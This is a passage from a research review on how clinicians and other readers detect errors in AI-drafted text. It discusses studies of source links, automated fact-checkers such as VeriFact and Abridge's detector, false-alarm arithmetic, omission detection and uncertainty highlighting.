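Readers who checked citations gave lower trust ratings. When they had checked a random citation, average trust was 7.55, not statistically different from the 7.73 for answers without any citation. Checking may have lowered their trust, but people who already doubt an answer are also more likely to check it, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Ding and colleagues interpret checking mainly as a sign of low trust.

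Seeing a random citation also didn't lower trust in the answers that followed. If clinicians react the same way, one bad link won't make them more careful with the rest of the draft.

The study can't show that citations caused anyone to miss an error, because the researchers didn't record whether ChatGPT's answers were right. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), an evaluation of quotations in AI answers to clinical questions, cites earlier research that readers often treat citations as proof, and notes that health professionals may not have time to check them.

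### Readers who leave the links unopened

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. Four of the answers came with links to three real web pages, most of them accurate and relevant. The experiment recorded both clicks and errors.

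When Theta answered without an explanation, source links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4%. When Theta also explained its answer, the links reduced agreement with wrong answers by less, from 82.8% to 76.9%. Explanations without links made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, much as in the CSIRO study.

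According to the tracking data, most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a source link, and 45 clicked links in all four tasks that offered them. The results below are for the questions that Theta got wrong.

| Situation | Participants' answers that were correct |
|---|---|
| No links offered | 19.5% |
| Links offered, none clicked | 24.2% |
| Links offered, at least one clicked | 37.0% |

The overall result with links is a weighted average of the last two rows. If s is the share of cases in which people open a link, then

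detection with links = s × (rate when opened) + (1 − s) × (rate when unopened)

People clicked in 25% of these cases. They answered correctly only 37.0% of the time when they clicked and 24.2% when they didn't, so the overall rate was 27.4% (0.25 × 37.0% + 0.75 × 24.2%). If everyone had clicked, the rate would probably still have been below 37.0%, because people who choose to click may be more careful. People also took longer when they clicked, averaging 2.11 minutes per question compared with 1.08 when they didn't.

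This calculation helps reconcile the experiments. In *Traceable Text*, a question gave readers a strong reason to use the links, and the CSIRO team excluded people who seldom opened the evidence. s was probably high in both studies, and evidence from the source helped a great deal. In the experiment with random citations, s was about 0.1 even with a generous definition of checking, so the content of the sources could have little effect on most ratings.

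An unopened link could also do harm if it reassures the reader. Kim and colleagues found that links made people more confident even when Theta was wrong, raising average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 for answers without an explanation. People who left the links unopened did slightly better than people who had no links, but the comparison isn't fair because they chose whether to open the links. The evidence that links reassure readers is reasonably good, but evidence that this reassurance makes them miss more errors is still lacking.

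In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 5,151 people in which indicators of sources and of the AI's confidence slightly changed first impressions of an answer. The effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct, but clinicians who sign a draft usually aren't told afterward whether it was right. Participants were skeptical of medical answers whichever indicator they carried.

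### Getting readers to look

People seem to check more when they are being watched. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues ran a smaller study in which people thought aloud while a researcher observed them. The click rate was 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. The tasks also differed, so observation may not explain the whole gap. The sessions for *Traceable Text* and click-to-inspect both took place on video calls with a researcher present, so they can't show how often people would use the links when working alone.

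People using ordinary chatbots rarely check references. In a user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over and clicking on references of any system, at about 22% and 12%. Users still reported high satisfaction, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

Layout can affect how often readers look at sources. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, compared four ways of presenting sources with 394 participants and found that people hovered over sources substantially more when the design made them highly visible. Readers in the chatbot study hovered more often than they clicked on every system. Both results favor designs like *Traceable Text*, where the evidence is already on the screen and readers can find it by moving the mouse.

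Abridge's links in Epic require more effort because they are behind a menu, and a clinician would have to decide dozens of times a day whether to check them. More hovering doesn't prove better error detection. The students who consulted more papers did not make significantly more corrections.

### Experiments with clinicians

No published experiment appears to have compared how many errors clinicians catch in the same AI drafts with and without source links. Parambath and colleagues tested click-to-inspect with clinicians but measured usability instead. The nearest evidence is in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, which examined whether physicians completed questionnaires about patients' charts faster when they had access to a summary.

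The summaries did not save a statistically significant amount of time, but all the physicians said they were likely or very likely to use such summaries in practice, and 87.5% thought the summaries would improve speed. The researchers suggest that a questionnaire may understate the benefit, because in practice physicians return to a chart many times and have to remember what they were looking for.

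Physicians' comments show that some ignored the whole summary after noticing what seemed to be minor inaccuracies, a reaction quite unlike overreliance. A source link could help these readers by showing that an apparent error was in fact correct, or that a real error was confined to one line. An experiment that counted only missed errors would not measure this benefit.

Clinicians, unlike the patients in *Traceable Text*, can also read a note without a translation, so links may add little for them on a short note. Links should help more in a long chart, where finding the right passage takes most of the effort. They could also help a lot with errors like the wrongly expanded abbreviations in the paediatric trial, but only if the clinician thought to hover over an expansion that looked normal.

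## Programs that check each statement against the record

With source links, the clinician has to choose which statements to check. A program can instead compare every statement in a draft with the source and pick out the doubtful ones before the clinician starts reading. The software can then flag those statements or correct them itself.

### How VeriFact works

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a Stanford program of the same name that checks text about a patient against the notes in the patient's record:

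1. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, splits the draft into simple claims. "A 77-year-old man with atrial fibrillation" becomes one claim about age and another about the heart.
2. The same model splits the notes in the record into simple facts and stores each with its date and the type of note.
3. For each claim, a search program retrieves related facts by meaning and by shared words, and another program ranks them by relevance. The best versions retrieved 50 facts per claim.
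4. The language model compares the claim with those facts, labels it and writes a reason.

Each claim gets one of three labels. "Supported" means the record fully backs the claim. "Not supported" means the record contradicts the claim or backs only part of it. "Not addressed" means the record has nothing about it, so the claim may be invented or may be new information the clinician wants to add.

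Click-to-inspect finds the most similar sentence, but VeriFact checks whether many facts, taken together, agree with the claim. This helps catch invented causes. In one example, an AI summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason a patient was put on a breathing tube. Several nursing entries recorded that the tube was for a procedure, and VeriFact labeled the claim not supported.

Splitting the text can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. The model derived from this the claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eyes. A flag on that claim would confuse a clinician, because nobody would read the original sentence that way.

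### VeriFact's agreement with clinicians

Chung and colleagues took 100 patients from a public database of hospital records. For each patient, they took the hospital course written by a clinician and asked a language model to write another. They divided the texts into 13,290 statements, counting both whole sentences and simple claims. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labeled each statement, which took a total of 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per judgment. At that pace, a clinician would need two hours to check a 50-statement draft.

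| AI-written summaries | Clinicians' agreement with each other | VeriFact's best agreement with the clinicians' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Simple claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

NEJM AI published the study in December 2025, according to the dataset's release page, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026). Fox and colleagues cite 93.2% agreement for the best configuration in the published version.

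Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at checking facts against a record. The comparison is not quite fair, because it measures how often clinicians agree with one another but how often VeriFact agrees with their consensus. A consensus has fewer mistakes than one person's labels, so a single clinician would probably also agree with it more often than with a colleague.

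Overall agreement is also a poor guide to errors, for the same reason that overall accuracy was in the CSIRO experiment. In the breathing tube example, a program that approved everything would have matched VeriFact on 27 of the 30 claims.

Clinicians agreed much less about errors. Among simple claims from AI summaries that at least one of the three clinicians labeled as not supported, agreement was only 34.0%. When three people split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, which is 33%. The figure suggests that clinicians usually split over these claims and that all three rarely called the same claim unsupported. Agreement is low partly because this group includes every claim that a single clinician mislabeled by accident. Still, even a program that matched the consensus perfectly would show many flags that an individual clinician would dispute.

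### Abridge's detector

Abridge checks its visit notes against the transcript and some information from the health record. According to Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, the company trained its own language model on more than 50,000 examples, some from public datasets and some from clinical transcripts and notes. The model gives each claim one of five grades of support:

- **Directly supported:** the transcript states it.
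- **Reasonable inference:** most clinicians would infer it. If the doctor continues metformin and monitors HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, the note can mention diabetes.
- **Questionable inference:** it is plausible, but so are other interpretations.
- **Unmentioned:** nothing in the transcript suggests it.
- **Contradiction:** the transcript conflicts with it, as when the note records "denies chest pain" for a patient who reported chest pain.

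Abridge rates the severity of unsupported claims separately, as minimal, moderate or major. A major error is likely to worsen care or has a real chance of causing substantial harm. Abridge considers errors that affect care more severe when they are hard to notice, such as a slightly wrong dose. The metoprolol error in the invented visit note would be a good candidate for a major rating.

Abridge tested the detector on an internal collection of more than 10,000 realistic encounters, in which it had altered some claims to make them unsupported. The detector caught 97% of the unsupported claims, while OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 82%. But Abridge built both the detector and the test, and it doesn't report how often the detector marks correct claims as unsupported. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current general-purpose models may do better.

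### How false alarms add up

Because most statements in a draft are correct, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false flags than true ones. Let p be the share of statements that are unsupported, s the share of those that the program flags (its sensitivity), and f the share of correct statements that it flags by mistake. Then

share of flags that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Take a note with 50 statements and the CREOLA rate of 1.47% unsupported, which gives 0.735 unsupported statements per note. With Abridge's sensitivity of 97%, the program flags 0.71 of them on average. The number of false flags depends on f:

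| Assumed false alarm rate | True flags per note | False flags per note | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 | 2.46 | 22% |
| 2% | 0.71 | 0.99 | 42% |
| 1% | 0.71 | 0.49 | 59% |

Roughly one flag in five is right at a false alarm rate of 5%, and about three in five are right at 1%. Sensitivity affects this share much less. With GPT-4o's sensitivity of 82% and a 5% false alarm rate, 20% of the flags would be right, almost the same as with a sensitivity of 97%.

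These inputs come from different systems. The CREOLA rate describes sentences that GPT-4 wrote about mock consultations, Abridge measured its sensitivity on claims it had altered, and the false alarm rates are assumptions. The table shows how the numbers interact, but it doesn't predict the performance of any product.

Suki, another scribe company, tested a detector on the 1,878 sentences in 40 expert reference notes from a public collection (Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues, 2026, *Objectify, Don't Delete*). Clinicians who couldn't see the detector's output marked 44 sentences as unsupported. An adjudicator then reviewed every disagreement between the clinicians and the detector, which raised the total to 102, or 5.4% of the sentences. By this final standard, 57% of the detector's flags were right and the other 75 were false alarms.

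These figures imply a sensitivity of about 97% and a false alarm rate of about 4%, very close to the first row of the table. A larger share of Suki's flags were right mainly because unsupported sentences were more common in its notes. At the CREOLA rate, about a quarter of the same detector's flags would be right.

Even the 57% is probably too high, because the adjudicator could see the detector's verdicts and may have found them persuasive. Only 21% of the flags were right when judged against the clinicians' original labels. The true figure is likely in between, since the clinicians also missed real errors.

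Suki's detector flagged at least one sentence as unsupported in 86% of 1,446 notes from actual use. Flags therefore need to mark the specific statement, because a general warning at the top would appear on most notes and clinicians would soon ignore it.

Tests with planted errors can make a detector look more precise than it would be in practice. In *CuraView*, Ye, Kong and colleagues (2026) organized each patient's record into a network of linked diagnoses, drugs, results and dates, and used it to check 1,103 sentences from 50 hospital summaries. Their detector caught 90.9% of the statements that contradicted the record, and 76.5% of its contradiction flags were right. But software had created the errors by rewriting sentences, and the share of correct flags depends on how many errors it created. In drafts with fewer errors, a larger share of the flags would be false.

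CuraView was also much worse at identifying the type of error. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right, it scored 0.59 for medication errors and 0.15 for reversed negations, such as a false "no history of diabetes". A clinician could therefore see the right sentence flagged with a misleading reason.

### Correcting the draft or showing a flag

Abridge fixes detected errors before the clinician sees the draft. A second program takes each suspect claim, along with the detector's reason for flagging it, and corrects the claim, deletes it or dismisses the alarm as false. In Abridge's example, a patient says they take Prozac and then corrects this to Lexapro. The first draft lists Prozac, and the program changes it to Lexapro.

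The main advantage of these programs is that they can correct errors nobody has noticed. Most physicians in Biro's simulation sent each faulty reply without correcting its error, so removing errors beforehand could prevent more harm than any reading aid. If the 97% rate held in practice and every correction worked, the 0.7 unsupported statements per note in the calculation would fall to about 0.02.

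But false alarms do more damage in this design, because the program can remove a true statement without leaving a trace, whereas a clinician can dismiss a false flag in a few seconds. For example, if the doctor in the invented visit had examined the lungs silently, the program might delete a correct "lungs clear". At a 5% false alarm rate, about 2.5 correct statements per note would reach the correction step, and Abridge doesn't report how many of its false alarms that step recognizes.

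A sensible compromise might be to correct errors that can be resolved from the transcript, such as the one about Prozac, and flag those that only the doctor can resolve, such as one about an examination done in silence. The doctor would then see only a few questions, which they could answer from memory.

Research on automatic revision gives this approach some support. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had a small language model write discharge instructions from real hospital notes. Clinicians who didn't know which version they were reading counted 29 unsupported or contradictory items in the originals. They counted 22 after the model revised its text with feedback from a hallucination detector and 31 after it revised without one, so the improvement seems to have come from the detector.

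The researchers then trained the model to prefer revised texts, which reduced the count to 15. Eight of those 15 contradicted the source, the same number as in the original drafts, so the training reduced additions but not contradictions. The counts are small, but contradictions are among the errors a clinician would most want the software to remove.

Revision can also damage correct text. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues at the health company Optum tested a system that checks a note and sends it back to the model for up to three rounds of revision. When a small model rewrote the whole note to fix one section, it sometimes damaged another, for example by copying the plan into the assessment. The team therefore blocked changes to any section without a reported problem.

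Revision raised the share of GPT-4.1's notes that passed the checks from 74.8% to 98.4%. The notes may not have become that much more accurate, because the same checks determined what was revised and what was accepted, so any error they can't detect would remain after every round.

A clinician reviewing an automatically corrected draft has fewer errors to find, but the remaining errors are the ones the detector missed. Automatic correction could therefore make signed notes safer even if the clinician caught a smaller share of the errors left in the draft. To measure both effects, researchers would need to count errors before correction, after correction and after the clinician's review.

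### Degrees of support

Many false alarms are disagreements about how far a note may go beyond the speaker's words. Most of the 75 false alarms at Suki flagged ordinary clinical summarizing, such as paraphrases of the patient's account.

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Literal Summarization* that the share of claims marked as unsupported depends heavily on what counts as support. At the company Augnito, they had a language model check 100 AI-written visit notes under two sets of instructions. When the model accepted only what someone had said explicitly, it marked an average of 35.2% of claims as unsupported. When it could also accept synonyms and reasonable medical inferences, and look up terms in medical references, it marked 9.1%. Human reviewers marked 10.4%.

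In one transcript, the patient takes Zestril and the note lists lisinopril, the generic name for the same drug. The strict check wrongly rejected this. The patient also has burning pain after meals and takes ibuprofen every day. The doctor orders a test for bacteria that cause ulcers but never names a diagnosis, and the note records peptic ulcer disease. The lenient check accepted that as a valid inference.

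It also accepted a plan to consider referral to a stomach specialist, which the doctor had never mentioned, because guidelines recommend it if symptoms persist. This seems too lenient, because a guideline can support a referral without showing that this doctor planned one. The close match between 9.1% and 10.4% doesn't resolve this concern, since two reviewers can flag the same share of claims without flagging the same ones.

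The checking instructions in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) treat certainty as part of the claim, so a note that asserts a finding contradicts a source that only raises it as a possibility. If a doctor only suspected an ulcer, for example, the program would flag "peptic ulcer disease" in the note.

The detectors divide the range in different places:

| Relation to the source | VeriFact | Abridge | CuraView |
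|---|---|---|---|
| The source states it | Supported | Directly supported | Strong support |
| It is a likely inference | No separate label | Reasonable inference | Weak support |
| It is one of several plausible inferences | No separate label | Questionable inference | No separate label |
| The source is silent | Not addressed | Unmentioned | No support |
| The source conflicts with it | Not supported | Contradiction | Contradiction |

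Ye and colleagues count long-term metformin use as weak support for diabetes. Doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, so a program that simply labeled the diabetes statement "supported" would hide a real possibility of error. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) argue in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* that an interface should show what kind of support a statement has, such as a quotation, a paraphrase or an inference that rests on an assumption. They warn that readers may not question a statement labeled "supported". Their proposal is untested, but a label such as "inferred from metformin" would give a clinician something specific to confirm.

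The choice of threshold for a flag can greatly change the result. In the re-review of scribe notes by Fox and colleagues, a more lenient instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the model confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Fatehi and colleagues exclude some unsupported claims from their accuracy score because clinicians write them by convention, including statements that a patient lacks a relevant symptom. This reduces false alarms but could also let through "denies chest pain" when nobody had asked the patient about it.

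### When the record is wrong

All of these checks rely on the source being right. VeriFact treats everything in the patient's notes as true, including errors that a clinician corrected in a later note. It would also label much of a correct draft as "not addressed" if the patient's earlier records were at another hospital.

An outdated dose in an old note can mislead VeriFact, just as it can mislead a reader who follows a source link. Changing how the program presented the stored dates made little difference to its agreement with clinicians, although the dates should help it identify outdated doses. Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that the judging model was insensitive to time. VeriFact did better when it searched the whole record instead of only the current hospital stay, but a wider search also brings in more old doses.

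A transcript can also be wrong. Gupta and colleagues classed six of Suki's flags as false alarms because the speech recognition program had transcribed something incorrectly or confused the speakers. One flag was for a 4 mg dose of Lasix, a drug that removes excess fluid, and no such dose exists. The note matched the transcript, but a clinician would still want the flag.

One partial remedy is to compare the sources with each other. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) covers programs that read a clinical note, query the record's structured tables and check whether the two are consistent. Such a check could reveal that a clinic note lists 50 mg while the current order is for 25 mg. It couldn't determine which dose the patient takes, so a person would still have to ask.

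### Omissions need a separate test

A program that checks the draft one statement at a time won't find the missing apixaban. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that asking a language model to look for anything missing doesn't help much either. They built 500 pairs of notes, with the two notes in each pair differing by a single error. The faulty note lacked a fact from the consultation in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered fact in the other 202.

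The researchers then tested eight ways of asking a model to score the notes. A score of 0.5 means the model did no better than chance at telling a faulty note from its intact version. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the question or taking a vote among several answers didn't solve the problem.

It helped to turn the search for gaps into a series of specific questions. The program first lists the facts that the transcript establishes and then checks whether each one is in the note. Fox and colleagues tried this in two forms:

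| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One long instruction that covers all the steps | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The separate checks identify the missing fact and its severity, which a clinician could act on at once. The single instruction finds more omissions and costs about a tenth as much when each consultation has one note. Both methods miss most omissions. They also fail when a fact missing from one section appears elsewhere in the note, for example when the examination section lacks a finding that the doctor's conclusion still relies on.

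Suki's omission detector also checks facts one by one, and it caught far more. It found 79% of the facts that clinicians had marked as missing from the 40 reference notes, and 56% of its flags matched theirs. In actual use, however, it reported at least one omission in 97% of notes. A busy doctor would probably leave out many of those facts on purpose, so a useful omission detector has to account for a fact's importance as well as its absence.

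That judgment is harder for a hospital summary, which leaves out most of the chart on purpose. To flag the apixaban, a program would have to determine from the whole chart that the next doctor must know this blood thinner was stopped.

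## Does highlighting doubtful passages help readers?

Designers use highlights to direct busy readers to the few statements that need checking. But highlights may also make unmarked text look as if someone has approved it. To find out whether highlights help, researchers need to measure how many errors readers catch in highlighted text, how many they miss elsewhere, and how much time they lose on highlighted text that was correct.

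### What a highlight can stand for

Some highlights mark statements that failed a check against the record, such as statements that VeriFact labels "not supported". Others mark places where the language model was uncertain about a word or where its repeated drafts differed. A yellow mark looks the same whichever method produced it, so a clinician may not know whether to look for a conflicting order or ignore a quirk of wording.

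Word probability is the cheapest measure. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and calculates a probability for every token it could write next. For the token t at position i, this is

pᵢ = P(tᵢ | source, t₁, t₂, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The source is the transcript or chart, and t₁ to tᵢ₋₁ are the tokens already written. An interface can highlight every word whose probability is at or below a threshold, such as 50%. The table applies this rule to the invented patient's note, with one correct phrase added. The probabilities are also invented.

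| Draft text | Word scored | Probability | Highlighted? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "metoprolol 50 mg" | "50" | 0.80 | No | No |
| "lungs clear" | "clear" | 0.92 | No | No |
| "denies chest pain" | "denies" | 0.65 | No | No |
| "describes poor sleep" | "describes" | 0.30 | Yes | Yes |

The only highlight is on the correct phrase. Even if nobody mentioned the metoprolol dose at the visit, "50" is a predictable continuation because it is a common dose. "Describes" gets a low probability because "reports" or "mentions" would fit equally well. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, point out the same problem in computer code, where a new variable can have many suitable names, each with a low probability. The omission of apixaban can't be highlighted this way because there is no word to score.

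*Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) tested a related score, token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. The test used 200 discharge summaries, half written by doctors and half by a language model, in which medical experts had marked the unsupported passages. The chance that an unsupported word had higher entropy than a supported one was between 0.43 and 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. Highlights based on token entropy would therefore be close to random. The models were small, though, and hadn't written the text they scored, so a large model scoring its own draft might do better.

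Xiao and colleagues got much better results by running each summary through the model twice, with the patient's record and without it. They then compared the two probabilities of each word:

log P(word | record, earlier words) − log P(word | earlier words)

If the record raises the probability of "25" from 0.20 to 0.90, the difference in log probability is log 4.5, or about 1.5. If "clear" has a probability of 0.92 with or without the record, the difference is 0, and the word is fluent but has no visible basis in the record. A classifier that combined this difference with hundreds of other measurements scored between 0.81 and 0.94. But only about 2% of the text in the AI summaries was unsupported, and the classifier's average precision on those summaries was at most 0.29. Averaged over the possible thresholds, roughly seven in ten highlighted words would be wrongly flagged.

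A program can also ask the model for many versions of the same text and highlight statements on which they disagree. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpanUQ*, compared each statement in an answer with 20 other answers from the same model and calculated

uncertainty = contradicting answers / (supporting answers + contradicting answers)

Suppose that 16 of 20 extra drafts give the metoprolol dose as 50 mg, two give 25 mg and two don't mention a dose. The uncertainty is 2/18, or 0.11, so if 50 mg is wrong, it would probably get no highlight.

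Five annotators checked 2,000 of these statements, all from answers to general questions, against outside references. They judged 77.7% of the 291 statements with an uncertainty of 0.5 or more to be wrong (226 errors), along with 8.6% of the other 1,709 (about 147 errors). Highlighting only statements at or above that threshold would therefore have left about 39% of the errors unmarked. Zhang and colleagues call these unmarked errors confident hallucinations, because the model makes the same mistake in version after version. They suggest a lower threshold of about 0.3 for medical text, which would mark more errors but also more correct statements.

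### Underlined words in dictated text

The most direct evidence about unmarked errors comes from an experiment with 16 people in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008). Participants dictated short passages of news text and then clicked on the errors in the transcript. Each person checked 20 plain transcripts and 20 with red underlining beneath words that the recognition software had scored as uncertain. The software corrected each error as soon as someone clicked it, so the experiment measured only detection. Participants could no longer see the original passage, so they had to check from memory, much like a doctor reviewing a visit note.

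| | Plain text | Underlined text |
|---|---|---|
| All errors caught | 81% | 84% |
| Errors with visible underlining in the underlined version | 81% | 92% |
| Errors without it | 82% | 71% |
| Average checking time per passage | 9.0 s | 9.7 s |
| Average number of clicks on correct words | 5.4 | 4.1 |

Only the gain on underlined errors was statistically significant. The drop on unmarked errors could be due to chance (p = 0.085), but if real, it would explain why the overall rate hardly changed. False alarms did little harm here. Participants didn't click on everything marked in red, and the difference in time was not significant. However, a 20-word passage is far quicker to recheck than a hospital summary.

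These results suggest a rule for when highlights are worth having. Let m be the share of errors that the program highlights, g the gain in detection for those errors and l the loss for the rest. Then

change in detection rate = mg − (1 − m)l

In this experiment, underlining raised the detection of marked errors (g) and lowered the detection of unmarked errors (l) by 11 percentage points each, so it could help overall only if it marked more than half of the errors. The published averages imply that it marked about 62%, which gives a net gain of 2.6 points, close to the observed 3. With the 97% sensitivity that Abridge reported for its detector, the gain would be about 10 points. That estimate is probably optimistic, because readers who learn that a program is nearly always right may check unmarked text even less, which would increase l.

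Vertanen and Kristensson also put an underlined gap where a word might be missing. Speech recognition software can do this because it compares candidate transcriptions, some of which include a word that the final one leaves out. If a language model omits apixaban from a draft and the drug was never among its candidate words, the software has no such gap to mark.

*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025), which included a study with 36 participants, found that confidence scores from newer speech recognition systems correlated with accuracy but still missed many errors or produced many false alarms.

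### Highlights in code and search answers

Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 30 programmers three short tasks, each starting from flawed AI-generated code. Each participant did one task without highlights, one with highlights on low-probability words, and one with highlights on code that would probably need changing. The researchers predicted those changes from the edits other programmers had made to the same code, so these highlights were close to an answer key.

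| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit 10 minutes) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests that the finished code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted code left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Other code left unchanged | 79.3% (all code) | 80.9% | 87.1% |

Participants worked significantly faster with highlights on likely edits than with highlights on low-probability words, but the differences in how many tests their code passed could be due to chance. Highlighting low-probability words had no measurable benefit over showing code without highlights. These highlights often fell on correct code, and one participant said "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". Even when likely edits were highlighted, some participants didn't know whether to delete the marked code or add to it.

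This experiment gives no sign that highlights on likely edits falsely reassured people and made them less careful elsewhere. The last row of the table shows that participants with highlights left more of the unmarked code unchanged, but it compares that code with all the code in the condition without highlights. The highlights had already set aside the code most in need of changes. The published rates allow a rough correction. The highlights covered about 23% of the code. Without them, participants left 53.5% of that same portion and 79.3% of all the code unchanged, so they must have left about 87% of the rest unchanged, almost exactly the same as with highlights.

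One task hints that highlighting may lead people to fix only the flagged text. Deleting a single highlighted character was enough to pass the tests, but the code still failed in an unusual case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine participants with that highlight made this mistake, as did two of the eleven without highlights. The three finished sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average instead of 7.5. A doctor could similarly fix a flagged dose and sign the draft without checking the rest. With so few participants, this result only justifies looking for the effect in a larger study.

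Highlights had a much larger effect in an experiment with search answers. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 120 people online to choose between pairs of cars using an AI search tool. Participants had to compare cargo space with length, and the tool often gave a wrong figure in the last of three tasks. One group saw plain answers, a second saw numbers with a probability of 50% or less highlighted in red, and a third also saw the remaining numbers highlighted in green.

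In the task with the wrong figure, 26% of participants chose correctly without highlights, 53% with red highlights and 58% with red and green. Most of the improvement came from people who asked the tool again after seeing a red number. Among those in the two highlight groups who had asked for the whole comparison at once, 15 of 31 asked a meaningful follow-up question, so about half of the people who most needed to check again didn't. In the previous task, where the answer was generally correct, 5 of 24 asked one, so the highlights led to only a little unnecessary checking.

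Spatharioti and colleagues designed the experiment to give highlights a fair chance of working. The wrong figure usually had a low probability, and they gave the tool the correct figures for any later question, so asking again was likely to fix the error. They also marked only numbers, which avoids false alarms about wording, such as the one on "describes". A health record could similarly limit marks to doses and test results. Green marks could do harm when a wrong number has a high probability, but the experiment didn't test that case. The wrong metoprolol dose in the invented patient's table would be marked green because its probability is high.

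### Clinicians checking AI drafts

No published trial appears to have compared similar groups of clinicians reviewing the same AI drafts with and without highlights to see whether highlights increase the share of errors they catch. *CARE*, the study of error flags mentioned earlier, included only three clinicians.

*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) tested a different aid, a record of the reasoning steps by which the model had inspected the image and reached its findings. One radiologist reviewed 100 AI-drafted reports alongside the X-rays, first without this record and then, two weeks later, with it. The radiologist identified clinically significant errors in eight reports without the record and in 11 with it, including the same eight. The median review time rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds.

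The reasoning may have helped the radiologist find the three extra errors, but the aided review always came second, so a second look alone might have found them. Three reports are also too few to rule out chance. If the result is real, the extra 18 seconds per report add up to about half an hour for 100 reports, or roughly ten minutes for each additional faulty report found. That could be a good use of time if the error was a missed tumor. However, the radiologist had to read the reasoning for every report, whereas a highlight should save time by leaving most of the text unmarked. Comparing the two sessions also can't show how many errors the radiologist missed both times.

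*Co-Annotator* (2026) describes a system that marks areas of eye scans and drafts findings about age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. Its discussion concludes that clinicians adopt such marks only if the marks are sparse and precise. Three of four residents said a confidence score was the most helpful feature. The study recorded how long the residents took and how confident they were, but the preferences of four residents are weak evidence of whether they would catch a wrong finding.

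### Translators and other readers

Professional translators who correct machine translations do work closer to a clinician's, because they edit fluent, mostly correct text with the source in front of them. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) studied 42 of these translators in two language directions and compared several kinds of highlights, including some based on model uncertainty and some made by people. The differences between human-made and automatic highlights were modest. How well highlights worked depended heavily on the subject of the text, the language and the editor's speed.

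If highlights made by people hardly outperform automatic ones, a better detector may not solve the problem, because the limit may be how editors respond to highlights. Physicians vary at least as much as translators, judging by how differently the doctors at Davis edited their notes, so an average result could hide differences between those who benefit from highlights and those who ignore them.

People may also become more cautious in general without getting better at finding errors. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested uncertainty highlights on law school admission questions and on numerical estimates. With highlights, fewer people moved their estimates all the way to the AI's answer, but a plain disclaimer had a similar effect. A disclaimer doesn't identify any particular error, so less reliance on the AI doesn't by itself show that highlights directed readers to errors. According to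 the paper, results from one task may not hold for another.

Highlights can instead mark the facts that support an answer, which makes them closer to source links than to marks of doubt. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, and these highlights helped them work faster. The paper cites earlier research in which good highlights reduced time and effort but poor ones made readers less accurate.

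### Attention, reassurance and false alarms

The case for highlights is strongest when readers have little time. A doctor with half a minute for a note can't check 50 statements but could check two highlighted ones. The speech and search experiments both suggest that people look at marked errors and correct more of them. Unlike source links, highlights can also help with a statement the reader had no reason to suspect.

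Highlighting one statement may make the others look safe. Zhang and colleagues warn that readers may reasonably assume someone has checked the rest, and advise designers to avoid any visual convention that implies this. The concern is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes mainly from a nonsignificant result among 16 people in 2008, and the corrected figures for the programmers are evidence against it. A trial with clinicians would need enough unhighlighted errors to measure whether highlighting makes clinicians miss more of them. A trial in which the program highlighted every error could not detect this harm.

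False alarms are easier to measure. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* describes a program that checked 1,000 radiology reports for errors. With a single instruction, it sent 192 reports to human reviewers, and only 6.3% of its flags were right. The researchers then added a step that extracts the relevant parts of each report and another that rechecks suspected errors. This second version sent 88 reports, and 15.9% of its flags were right. Both versions found 12 to 14 real errors. A reviewer would therefore open about 16 reports for every real error with the first version and about six with the second. At an assumed 20 seconds per report, that is roughly five minutes per error compared with two.

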